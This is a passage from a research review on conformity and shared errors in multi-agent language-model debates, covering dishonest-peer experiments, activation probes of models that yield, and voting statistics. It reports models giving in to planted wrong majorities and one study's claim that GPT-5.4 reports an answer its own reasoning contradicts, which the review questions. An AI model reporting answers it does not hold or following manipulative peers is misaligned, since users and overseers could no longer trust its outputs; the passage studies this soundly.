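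Another test swapped the two sides' labels and explanations, so that each listener read its own reasoning as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b both leaned toward whatever gpt-oss-20b had written, whether the prompt attributed it to the listener or to the peer. For this pair, the content mattered more than who was said to have written it, which fits the large effect of plausible arguments in the one-peer experiment.

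### Capability, length and style

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (ACL 2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues studied a model that reads five peers' responses and decides on their behalf. They secretly told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer and allowed them to invent sources. The deciding model doesn't answer before reading the responses, so the experiment measures its accuracy but can't count flips. Its prompt also tells it to base its answer on the other agents' responses, so a model that follows a wrong majority is partly following instructions.

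As expected, accuracy fell as the number of dishonest peers rose. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o with copies of itself as peers was right 54% of the time with five honest peers, 48% with two dishonest ones, 41% with three and 20% with five. The other models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-12B, also lost the most accuracy once dishonest peers formed a majority. So did o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, when its peers were played by GPT-4o.

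Ko and colleagues varied the capability of the model that wrote the wrong arguments. A Qwen2.5-7B decider scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when its three dishonest peers were also Qwen2.5-7B, and 22.6% when they were the larger Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o, a stronger model than either, lowered accuracy only to 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suspect that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own family. The prompt did not label the models' families, so any such effect must come from the writing itself.

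They call this effect perceived expertise, but the decider never learns who its peers are and may only be responding to better arguments. Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family and found no general advantage for the larger ones. The small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the larger ones, while the small Qwen model was much less persuasive. The peers in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment defended labels they had chosen themselves, whereas the dishonest peers had to make a false answer sound true, which may depend more on capability. The difference in tasks could also explain the disagreement, but neither experiment tests that.

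Ko and colleagues found that longer arguments lowered accuracy more, even when only one of the five peers was dishonest. They lengthened that peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions where the text states the answer, but hardly fell on questions where the text doesn't settle the answer and the correct response is to say so.

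In *Who Flips?*, by contrast, length had no consistent effect. The average flip rate stayed between 47% and 50% for arguments of one to ten sentences. Longer arguments made Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B flip about 10 points more often and made the three steadiest models flip slightly less, though those decreases could be due to chance. *Who Flips?* shows models a single argument, while the other experiment places a long wrong argument among shorter ones, where it may be more persuasive by comparison. Longer arguments also have room for more claims, so neither experiment separates the effect of length from that of content.

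Ko and colleagues told three dishonest peers to stress their expertise, cite logic and data, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy further than the wrong majority already had, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers emphasised expertise or logic. All three styles also lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on BBQ questions where the text gives the answer.

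### How sure the peer sounds

Researchers disagree on whether a confident peer is more persuasive. A bare assertion that the answer was correct raised Qwen3-Plus's adoption of it by 14 points, and Qwen2.5-14B lost to self-declared experts. But Hussain and Nielbo found across 23 models that a peer who asserts certainty persuades less than one who states the same answer plainly. GPT-4o adopted the answer at nearly the same rate with the assertion (64.8%) as without it (64.4%), though the margin of error of about 6 points leaves room for a modest effect either way.

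*Who Flips?* seems to support the sceptical side, because the answers that models kept had faced more confident wrong arguments than the answers they gave up. But this is a correlation, and the researchers did not deliberately vary confidence. In their main tests, each model also faced arguments it had written itself. If steadier models write more assertively, the same pattern would appear even if confidence had no effect.

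Much of the disagreement arises because the studies mean different things by confidence. Hao and colleagues add a claim that the answer is correct, which giving the answer already implies. Ko and colleagues tell some peers to stress their credibility, and those peers claim experience and authority, which would be real evidence if the claims were true. The study also compares them with peers who were already assertive, since one of the standard prompts for dishonest peers asks for an argument that sounds "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt". It therefore measures what claimed expertise adds to existing confidence. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal and Khanna on debates with one confidently wrong participant. A design like that can show the effect of confidence only if the same participant also makes the same argument tentatively.

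A peer's stated confidence should persuade a model only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. Across all 24,500 first answers in the experiments of Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong, so near-certainty from such a peer is weak evidence that its answer is correct. A much lower figure would be more informative, because confidence varied about three times as widely for wrong answers as for right ones. The debate prompts left out the confidence figures, so the agents could not use them.

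## Whether a model that yields has changed its mind

A plausible argument may convince a model that its first answer was wrong, or it may only change what the model writes. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction for people in 1955. In informational influence, a person treats the group's answer as evidence and revises her own estimate. In normative influence, she goes along because the group expects it, without changing her estimate. Either kind of influence could have led someone in Asch's experiment to name the wrong line.

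If a model yields to informational influence, its internal estimate should change, along with whatever depends on it. Under normative influence, its output should change while the computation behind the old answer continues. Models have no obvious counterpart to wanting a group's approval. The nearest candidate is training that rewarded agreeable replies, which Du and colleagues suspected had influenced their agents.

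One sign that a person has really accepted a group's view is that they still hold it after leaving the group. This test doesn't work for models, because a debate doesn't change a model's parameters, so a new session without the peers' messages starts from the same state whether or not they convinced it. Researchers instead compare the model's final answer with its activations, written reasoning or reported position during the debate.

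### A premise that nobody states

*Silent Dissent* uses statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". A model has to get from the building to Spain, which the paper calls the bridge, and from Spain to Madrid. Scripted peers then all say Rome, and nobody in the transcript mentions Spain. If a model that now answers "Rome" still represents Spain in its activations, it has kept a premise of the answer it gave up.

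The researchers had first tried to read the abandoned answer itself, using multiple-choice letters. To check this method, they had a coordinator order each agent to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. The readout should still have found the agent's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they switched to the bridge.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An established technique called the logit lens applies this conversion early, to the activations $h_\ell$ of an intermediate layer $\ell$. The newer Jacobian lens first multiplies them by a matrix $J_\ell$, which estimates how a change at that layer affects the last layer's activations $h_L$, averaged over ordinary text:

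$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $W_U$ and $\mathrm{norm}$ are the model's own final conversion. The correction is meant to reveal words the model is ready to use, even if it isn't about to write them.

The measure is how often the bridge appears among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of 128,000 or more, minus how often an unrelated control entity does, averaged over a chosen range of layers. A score of 0 means the bridge appeared as often as the control, and 0.85 means it appeared 85 percentage points more often.

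Four open-weight models first completed the statements alone. For each model, the researchers kept only the statements whose two steps it could also complete separately, which left 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595. Three peers then gave the same wrong completion, a moderator asked the model again, and the researchers took the reading at the start of its second answer.

They pre-registered the tests, fixing the prompt format, layers, question categories and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. The main hypothesis was that agents that yielded would still represent their original bridge. Another was that the Jacobian lens would show it better than the logit lens. The rule for choosing layers changed between models because the first rule left only one usable layer in Qwen3.6-27B. The new rule favours layers where the Jacobian lens does better, so the comparison of lenses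 for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.1-8B is biased towards the Jacobian lens.

### What the yielding models still represented

The table shows how often each model gave in, and the bridge reading for the agents that did. The last two columns give the results when a placeholder replaces the agent's own earlier answer in the transcript.

| Model | Yielded | Bridge reading after yielding | Yielded, earlier answer hidden | Bridge reading, earlier answer hidden |
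|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The main hypothesis held in all four models, though only barely for Llama-3.1-8B. With the logit lens, the researchers found almost nothing in the same layers (0.06 at most). But that contrast depends on the cutoff. When they compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the bridge above the control in Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.6-27B, though mostly outside the top 100. The traces are also faint at a cutoff of ten tokens, where the reading is 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models.

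In the first two columns, models that yield more seem to keep less of their premise. The researchers made a similar comparison by dividing each model's reading after yielding by its reading when peers agreed with it. They call the result an observation rather than a finding. Only the two extreme models fit the pattern, the ratio compares different sets of questions, and it has no margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B also had a different prompt format from the others.

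Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it had a much larger effect than any difference between peers in these tests. The model yielded on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Qwen2.5-72B also became easier to influence when Laustsen and colleagues removed its earlier label and explanation. A low yielding rate can therefore come from a model repeating what it has already written rather than from confidence in its answer.

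Agents that yielded also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer more than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned. This looks like informational influence, as though the agents had worked out why the peers might be right, but it may be mere association, because most of the peers' answers fit many bridges (a country contains many birth cities). Capital cities are the exception, since Rome implies Italy. Three of the models never yielded on capital-city questions, and Qwen3.6-27B yielded on them 14 times with almost no trace of the peers' bridge.

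### From a represented premise to a belief

In the hidden-answer runs, the question alone was enough to produce the bridge, so the bridge doesn't have to come from the agent's earlier answer. This weakens the case for calling these agents dissenters. A person who hears "Sagrada Familia" will think of Spain even if three friends have just persuaded her that the answer is Rome, though she can't see why it would be.

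A model that responds carefully to evidence would also keep some trace of its old answer. In the four-option calculation, a model that starts 98% sure and meets three independent dissenters should switch, but should still give its first answer a probability of 30%. A reading above zero therefore can't distinguish that model from one that is only going along with the others.

A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a peer merely mentioned a different bridge and the agent kept its answer, the bridge reading still fell from 0.50 to 0.19 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.52 to 0.20 in Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3.6-27B, that is about as low as the reading after yielding. When the coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer regardless of their own view, they obeyed almost every time, and their readings dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. Nobody had given those agents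 a reason to change their minds. Presumably an agent that knows what it must say doesn't need to work out the answer.

The researchers also tested whether agents that had yielded could still use the premise. They added the bridge's direction, the pattern of activations that the Jacobian lens associates with it, to these agents' activations. The original answer became the most likely next word in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated bridge's direction. There was no comparable effect in Gemma-4-E4B or Llama-3.1-8B. *Silent Dissent* says that the Qwen agents look like cases of public compliance without private acceptance, but this seems too strong. If pushing a model toward Spain produces Madrid, the model can still get from the bridge to the answer, but the same push might work on an agent that the peers had convinced. The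 test was also exploratory, and the researchers picked the strength of the push after seeing the results.

If agents that yield were still privately right, a majority vote over their hidden answers should be more accurate than one over their stated answers. In live debates among three copies of each model, the stated majority was at least as accurate as the hidden one for every model in the first round after the exchange (78% against 70% for Qwen3.6-27B). This is only weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because in three of the four models hardly any agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one.

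### Sound reasoning and a wrong answer

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their final answers in 22,500 runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a cluttered system log. The background text came from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a set of software bug reports, but the models didn't attempt the benchmarks' own tasks. Every prompt also contained a wrong code as a preliminary guess.

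In most runs, the prompt said that named auditors, such as Claude or GPT, would check the model's output. When it named two or more auditors, it also said they had already agreed on the wrong code. The auditors didn't exist and gave no arguments.

With background text from SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 found the right code every time without auditors, 97% of the time with one auditor and 23% of the time with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest score was 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong code once in 7,500 runs, but with one of the three kinds of background text it found the right code only about half the time, even without auditors.

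Shehata and Li then had a model from a different company score GPT-5.4's written reasoning. Against two auditors, its reasoning scored 0.68 on average while its accuracy was 0.23. They conclude that the model often derives the right answer and deliberately reports a false one to satisfy the group.

The score measures how much of the log's evidence the reasoning cites, which is narrower than whether the reasoning is sound. The judge gave 1 point if the reasoning cited none of the log's facts and 5 if it cited all three linked ones. Shehata and Li then divided by 5, so reasoning that cites none of the facts scores 0.2. The two figures are averages over all runs, right and wrong. Even if every correct run scored the full 5 points, the wrong runs would have averaged about 2.9. So GPT-5.4 did cite some of the relevant evidence when it went wrong, but many of those runs may never have reached the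 right code. Shehata and Li checked each run for the right code and for adoption of the wrong one, but their tables don't count the runs that contain both.

Another of Shehata and Li's scores is evidence against the word "deliberately". It rates whether the model's written reasoning identifies the contradiction between the log and the suggested code, with 1 meaning that it misses the contradiction entirely. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.84 without auditors and 1.63 with two. A model that knowingly reported a falsehood must have noticed the contradiction, but it may not have written that down. With text from another benchmark, GAIA, GPT-5.4 got every answer right without auditors but wrote out almost none of its derivation. Shehata and Li accept that the reasoning is informative only where a model normally writes out its steps.

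Models sometimes failed without conforming. With text from the third benchmark, Multi-Challenge, a single auditor who had endorsed nothing cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs and usually gave no verdict on the code.

The clearest sign that something other than evidence influences the models is the effect of name order. GPT-5.4 was right in 37% of GAIA runs when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and in 61% when it listed GPT first, although the order gives no information about which code is correct. This was the largest gap among 18 such pairs, and it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

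### Agreement that leaves the answer alone

Debaters can also change what they say about one another while keeping their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied this with 50 survey questions on political and social issues, none of which had a correct answer. The debaters were three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, a debater wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the peer's message and gave its current answer. The others saw only the reply.

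Qian also instructed the debaters to be friendly or hostile on some turns. The debaters reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones, depending on the group. A separate model that read the replies without the debaters' ratings usually judged the level of agreement the same way. Yet debaters changed their chosen option in only about 5% of turns, and 92% to 97% of final choices matched the first ones.

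The few changes mostly followed explicit concessions. Debaters that reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back switched options every time in all-GPT-5.6 groups and 55% of the time in mixed groups, though each kind of group had at most 20 such cases. Pressure alone changed far fewer answers. Qian secretly told some debaters to oppose whatever they had just read. This raised the share of their partners' replies that reported some disagreement from 26% to 76%, but the partners changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

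A model can keep its answer without holding a firm opinion. When shown only the question, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 46% to the option it had chosen. This rose to 93% once its own answer was in the prompt, and later arguments barely changed it. Arguments did affect how it rated its earlier reasoning. In exchanges where both sides disagreed, its endorsement fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale when it read a peer's objection instead of neutral filler of similar length. Inkling's endorsement hardly changed. Qian treats these figures as probabilities of a model's next answer in a particular context, not as lasting beliefs.

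The debaters often had little to change their minds about, because without any instruction about tone they already strongly agreed with about two thirds or more of the messages they read. Qian also suggests that members with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have anything new to tell each other. In one concession the paper describes, a debater changed its option after a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the debater had overlooked. That is much closer to informational influence than to going along with the group.

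## How debaters converge on errors they share

A group can end a debate on the same wrong answer in two ways. Some members may start with the right answer and give way to a wrong majority, or all of them may start with the same mistake, leaving nobody to point it out. How often each happens depends largely on how correlated the debaters' errors are.

### Five voters

Suppose five voters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

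$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

Five voters who always answer alike are worth only one voter, so their majority is right 70% of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 83.7% | 70% |
| The majority is wrong, but at least one voter is right | 16.1% | 0% |
| All five are wrong | 0.2% | 30% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 98.6% | 70% |

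If the voters with unrelated errors debate and all join the majority, the group is still right on 83.7% of questions. But every answer is now unanimous, so a unanimous answer is right only 83.7% of the time, down from 98.6% before the debate. Debate can beat the vote only on the 16.1% of questions where a correct minority might persuade the others. Voters with identical errors never have a correct minority, so they can gain no more from debating than from thinking again alone.

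Real groups lie between these extremes. If the five voters all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the majority is right 76.8% of the time. Shared errors also make unanimous mistakes much more common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges were all wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have all been wrong on less than one item.

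Adding voters doesn't solve this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each voter's judgment as the sum of a part that all voters share and a private part. Only the private parts cancel out as the group grows, so a majority of unlimited size is still wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

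Here $p$ is each voter's accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between the voters' underlying judgments, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the majority is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single voter.

### How repeated answers outweigh the question

Debate can spread errors from one model to another, which a simple vote cannot do. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. Estornell and Liu assume that a language model first infers a "latent concept" behind a question, the idea from which both the question and its answer come, and then writes a response that expresses it. If the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the concept is the scene in which someone reads the letter aloud.

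Suppose model $i$ reads the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the previous round. The probability that it now writes the response $z$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta, \phi_i),$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possible concepts and $\phi_i$ stands for whatever makes the model what it is, such as its training data. Without the product at the end, this is how the model would answer alone. The product adds the influence of the debate, because each response raises the weight of the concepts that would make that response likely.

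Suppose that, from the question alone, a model favours the right concept over a mistaken one by 9 to 1, and that each response expressing the mistake is twice as likely under the mistaken concept as under the right one. Three such responses reduce the odds to 9 to 8. A fourth makes them 16 to 9 in favour of the mistaken concept, and after ten it looks more than a hundred times as likely as the right one.

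Estornell and Liu prove three results about this process:

- If more and more responses express the same concept, that concept eventually determines the next response by itself. The question's contribution stays fixed while the repetitions multiply, so they swamp it.
- If all the agents are identical, then as their number grows, the chance that a round changes the concept they find most likely falls to zero. Responses written from one concept mostly point back to it.
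- Suppose a model finds a particular wrong concept a better explanation than the right one for more than half of the questions that come from the right one. Estornell and Liu call this a misconception. The more agents share it, the lower the group's expected accuracy after the last round.

The result about repeated responses applies when a wrong majority sways a correct minority, and the result about misconceptions applies when the debaters share a mistake from the start. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would help with misconceptions, because models trained on similar data probably share them.

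The proofs assume that once a model has inferred a concept, neither the question nor the peers' messages affect what it writes. The theory therefore barely accounts for a debater that checks one line of a peer's working against the question. The formula also multiplies the responses together as if each were separate evidence. A careful reader wouldn't do this with copies, since four exact copies of a peer counted only once in the Bayesian example. The theory describes debaters that treat repeated responses as separate evidence, but it doesn't show that language models have to.

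The first two results are also limits, so they don't show how quickly a group of three to seven agents gets stuck. In the example above, one argument a thousand times as likely under the right concept as under the mistaken one would outweigh nine repetitions of the mistake. A group can get stuck on the right answer in the same way.

Estornell and Liu tested the theory with GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They showed a model eleven responses and varied how many contained a randomly chosen answer. The more responses contained it, the more likely the model was to repeat it, as the theory predicts. On three of four question sets, debate also helped less when the first responses were more alike. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because models that agree at the start are often already right and have less to gain.

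Estornell and Liu then tried three ways of editing the responses between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps only the responses that differ most from one another, so a repeated answer has less influence. Quality pruning keeps the responses closest to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in each response, refutes them and writes a minimally corrected version. Nobody can compute the concepts directly, so Estornell and Liu estimate similarity from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

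With all three changes, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 79% on high-school MMLU questions, compared with 74% in ordinary debate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, they scored 69% instead of 63%. Mistral-7B gained only a point on MMLU and nothing on arithmetic, where the embeddings of different sums are similar. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. Diversity pruning, for instance, weakens correct majorities as well as wrong ones. If ten of eleven responses are correct, the five most varied will probably include the wrong one, raising its share from one in eleven to one in five.

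### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a debating group is worth. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data of 1913 showed that output per person fell as groups grew. Their measure comes from survey statistics. If $N$ votes have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as the average of

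$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. This effective team size equals $N$ when $\rho$ is 0, and 1 when $\rho$ is 1. If $\rho$ stays the same as the group grows, the effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate the correlation from how often agents agree:

$$\hat\rho_N = \frac{N A_{\text{pair}} - 1}{N - 1},$$

where $A_{\text{pair}}$ is the probability that two random draws from the group give the same answer. The subtraction corrects for draws that pick the same agent twice, so the estimate is simply the share of pairs of different agents that agree. They calculate it for the first answers and again after two rounds of revision. In a control they call self-correction, each agent sees its own earlier response in place of its peers'.

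The main experiments use up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on difficult MMLU questions (MMLU-Hard), GPQA-Diamond, and GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with numeric answers. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was 0.97 before debate and 0.94 after. On GSM-Hard, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with debate but ended at 0.42 with self-correction. The table shows the final results for groups of 30.

| Questions | Procedure | Pairs that agree | Unanimous groups | Unanimous and wrong |
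|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 94% | 80% | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 90% | 69% | 24% |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 78% | 47% | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 42% | 12% | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Debate | 93% | 76% | 48% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Self-correction | 87% | 57% | 35% |

On GPQA-Diamond, nearly two thirds of the groups that were unanimous after debate agreed on a wrong answer. Peers did not cause most of these shared errors, since the copies were unanimously wrong on 35% of questions even when they only reread their own answers. On MMLU-Hard, a vote over the first answers was right about 55% of the time, although 97% of pairs agreed. The copies must therefore have started with the same wrong answer on about two questions in five.

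On GSM-Hard, by contrast, only about a tenth of the first answers were right, probably because the prompt told agents to state their answer before their reasoning. Half of the pairs agreed, so at least 40% of pairs must have given the same wrong number before any debate. Many agents with other answers then switched during debate, and the share of groups that were unanimously wrong reached 26%, compared with 3% under self-correction. Few correct agents gave way. In groups of ten, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about 18 to one. Most of the new agreement on errors must therefore have arisen in a third way, with agents abandoning one wrong answer for a more popular wrong one.

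To describe how effective size changes with group size, Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation follows a power law, $\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$. For this they measure diversity by $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the group's answers in bits. A group split evenly between two answers scores 2, and a unanimous group scores 1. For GSM-Hard debates, the best fit is $c = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.014$. With 30 agents, that gives

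$$\rho_{30} = 0.57 \times 30^{-0.014} \approx 0.543, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.543} \approx 1.79,$$

which matches the measured value. The match alone proves little, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same data. They ran a better test by fitting it to groups of two, three and five and then predicting groups of seven to thirty. The average error was about 6% for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and 12% for Llama-3.1-8B.

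By the same formula, five agents are worth 1.55, so the next 25 add only about a quarter of an agent. They add so little because $\beta$ is almost zero, so the correlation hardly falls as the group grows. With self-correction, $\beta$ is about 0.25 and 30 agents are worth 6.1.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling with a simple model of conformity. An agent that doesn't hold the group's most common answer adopts it with probability $\alpha$ for each peer it sees holding it. If each agent sees $k$ peers in each of $\tau$ rounds, agreement rises from $\rho^{(0)}$ to approximately

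$$1 - (1 - \rho^{(0)})(1 - \alpha)^{k\tau}.$$

Group size doesn't appear in this expression, so larger groups end up just as correlated. The numbers of peers and rounds matter only through their product, so four peers for one round should have the same effect as one peer for four rounds. In the tests, groups with the same product reached similar levels of agreement, but on MMLU-Hard the gap reached 0.13 for small products. The researchers' estimates also suggest that $\alpha$ isn't constant. In GSM-Hard debates, the chance that a wrong agent learns from any one peer falls from 6.2% in groups of five to 1.4% in groups of thirty, much as De Marzo and colleagues' majority force weakened in larger groups. Changing who talks to whom may not help much either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that, for models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the pattern of connections does little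 to predict a group's outcome.

Effective team size has a serious weakness as a measure of shared error because it also counts agreement on right answers. Two agents with unrelated errors that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so the formula would give any number of such agents an effective size of at most about 1.2. Accurate models will therefore almost always have an effective size close to 1, whether or not they share errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculate the correlation between agents' correctness, which accounts for average accuracy but still rises when some questions are hard for every agent. After they adjust for difficulty, the correlation on MMLU-Hard is 0.74 with debate and 0.33 with self-correction, so debate itself appears to make the agents more dependent on one another.

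They also claim that independent samples from a model have zero correlation by construction, although their own first answers on MMLU-Hard agreed 97% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studies rough numerical estimates by small models, helps resolve this discrepancy. On any one question, a model's samples vary around its average answer in nearly unrelated ways, but that average is wrong, and every sample shares that error. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model therefore correlate at 0.906, so 30 samples are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

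### Models from different developers

One remedy is to use models that make different mistakes. To test whether such models exist, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on MMLU, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 open-weight models on questions with up to ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

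Two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often on MMLU than an estimate that ignored company. Accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often, even if they came from different companies. Random choice is a lenient baseline for this agreement, though, because some wrong options attract all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes using the other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong options are, then counting only the agreement beyond that. This correction helps explain the overlap, but a vote fails whether or not attractive wrong options caused the shared errors.

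Later measurements suggest that the strongest models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The average correlation between frontier models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a frontier model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07.

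The figures for the frontier models are based on few errors, since a model that is right 92% of the time makes about 32 mistakes on 400 comparisons. Some of these may be labelling errors in the dataset, which would make accurate models appear wrong on the same comparisons. Hossain and colleagues showed that random labelling errors hardly change the correlation for their open-weight judges, but those judges make many more mistakes of their own than the frontier models do. On a second dataset, where the three models were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60, so labelling errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

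Smaller and older models show a similar pattern. Li and Hai collected yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on four kinds of checking task. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and open-weight models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. These figures aren't comparable with those of Hossain and colleagues, because Li and Hai estimate the correlation of underlying judgments, which is usually higher than the direct correlation of errors. Belonging to the same family made no clear difference once they allowed for capability. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to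 0.3 between human forecasters.

Mixing models from different developers restores some independence, but much less than the number of developers suggests. Mixing strong models with weak ones restores more but can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The weak judges' errors were more independent but much more frequent. On the second dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did best.

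All of these measurements are of models that had not read one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran debates among 30 agents split equally between Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The mixed group's effective size was 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, 1.27 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.25 on GSM-Hard, compared with 1.12, 1.15 and 1.79 for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that, of the changes they tested, only mixing architectures raises the ceiling. But copies of Ministral-8B had a higher effective size than the mixed group on all three benchmarks (1.39, 1.56 and 2.45), though those results came from larger sets of questions. The formula also fits mixed groups poorly. On MMLU-Hard it gives an effective size of 1.8 for 30 agents, but the measured value was 1.34.

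A panel of different models sometimes helps considerably. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and the panel selected the best by agreement. This beat choosing the strong model's own most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by between half a point and 20 points. The models judged candidates without debating, so a correct minority could not be swayed by the majority.

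Most shared errors in a group of different models aren't unanimous, so it matters a great deal whether the minority with the correct answer keeps it during the debate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. On about 14% of the questions, then, the vote went against a model that had the correct answer. Replacing copies of one model with different models mostly turns errors that nobody in the group could correct into errors that a minority could correct, but a debate fixes these only if the minority keeps its answer long enough to persuade the others.

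## What flipping does to the group's final answer

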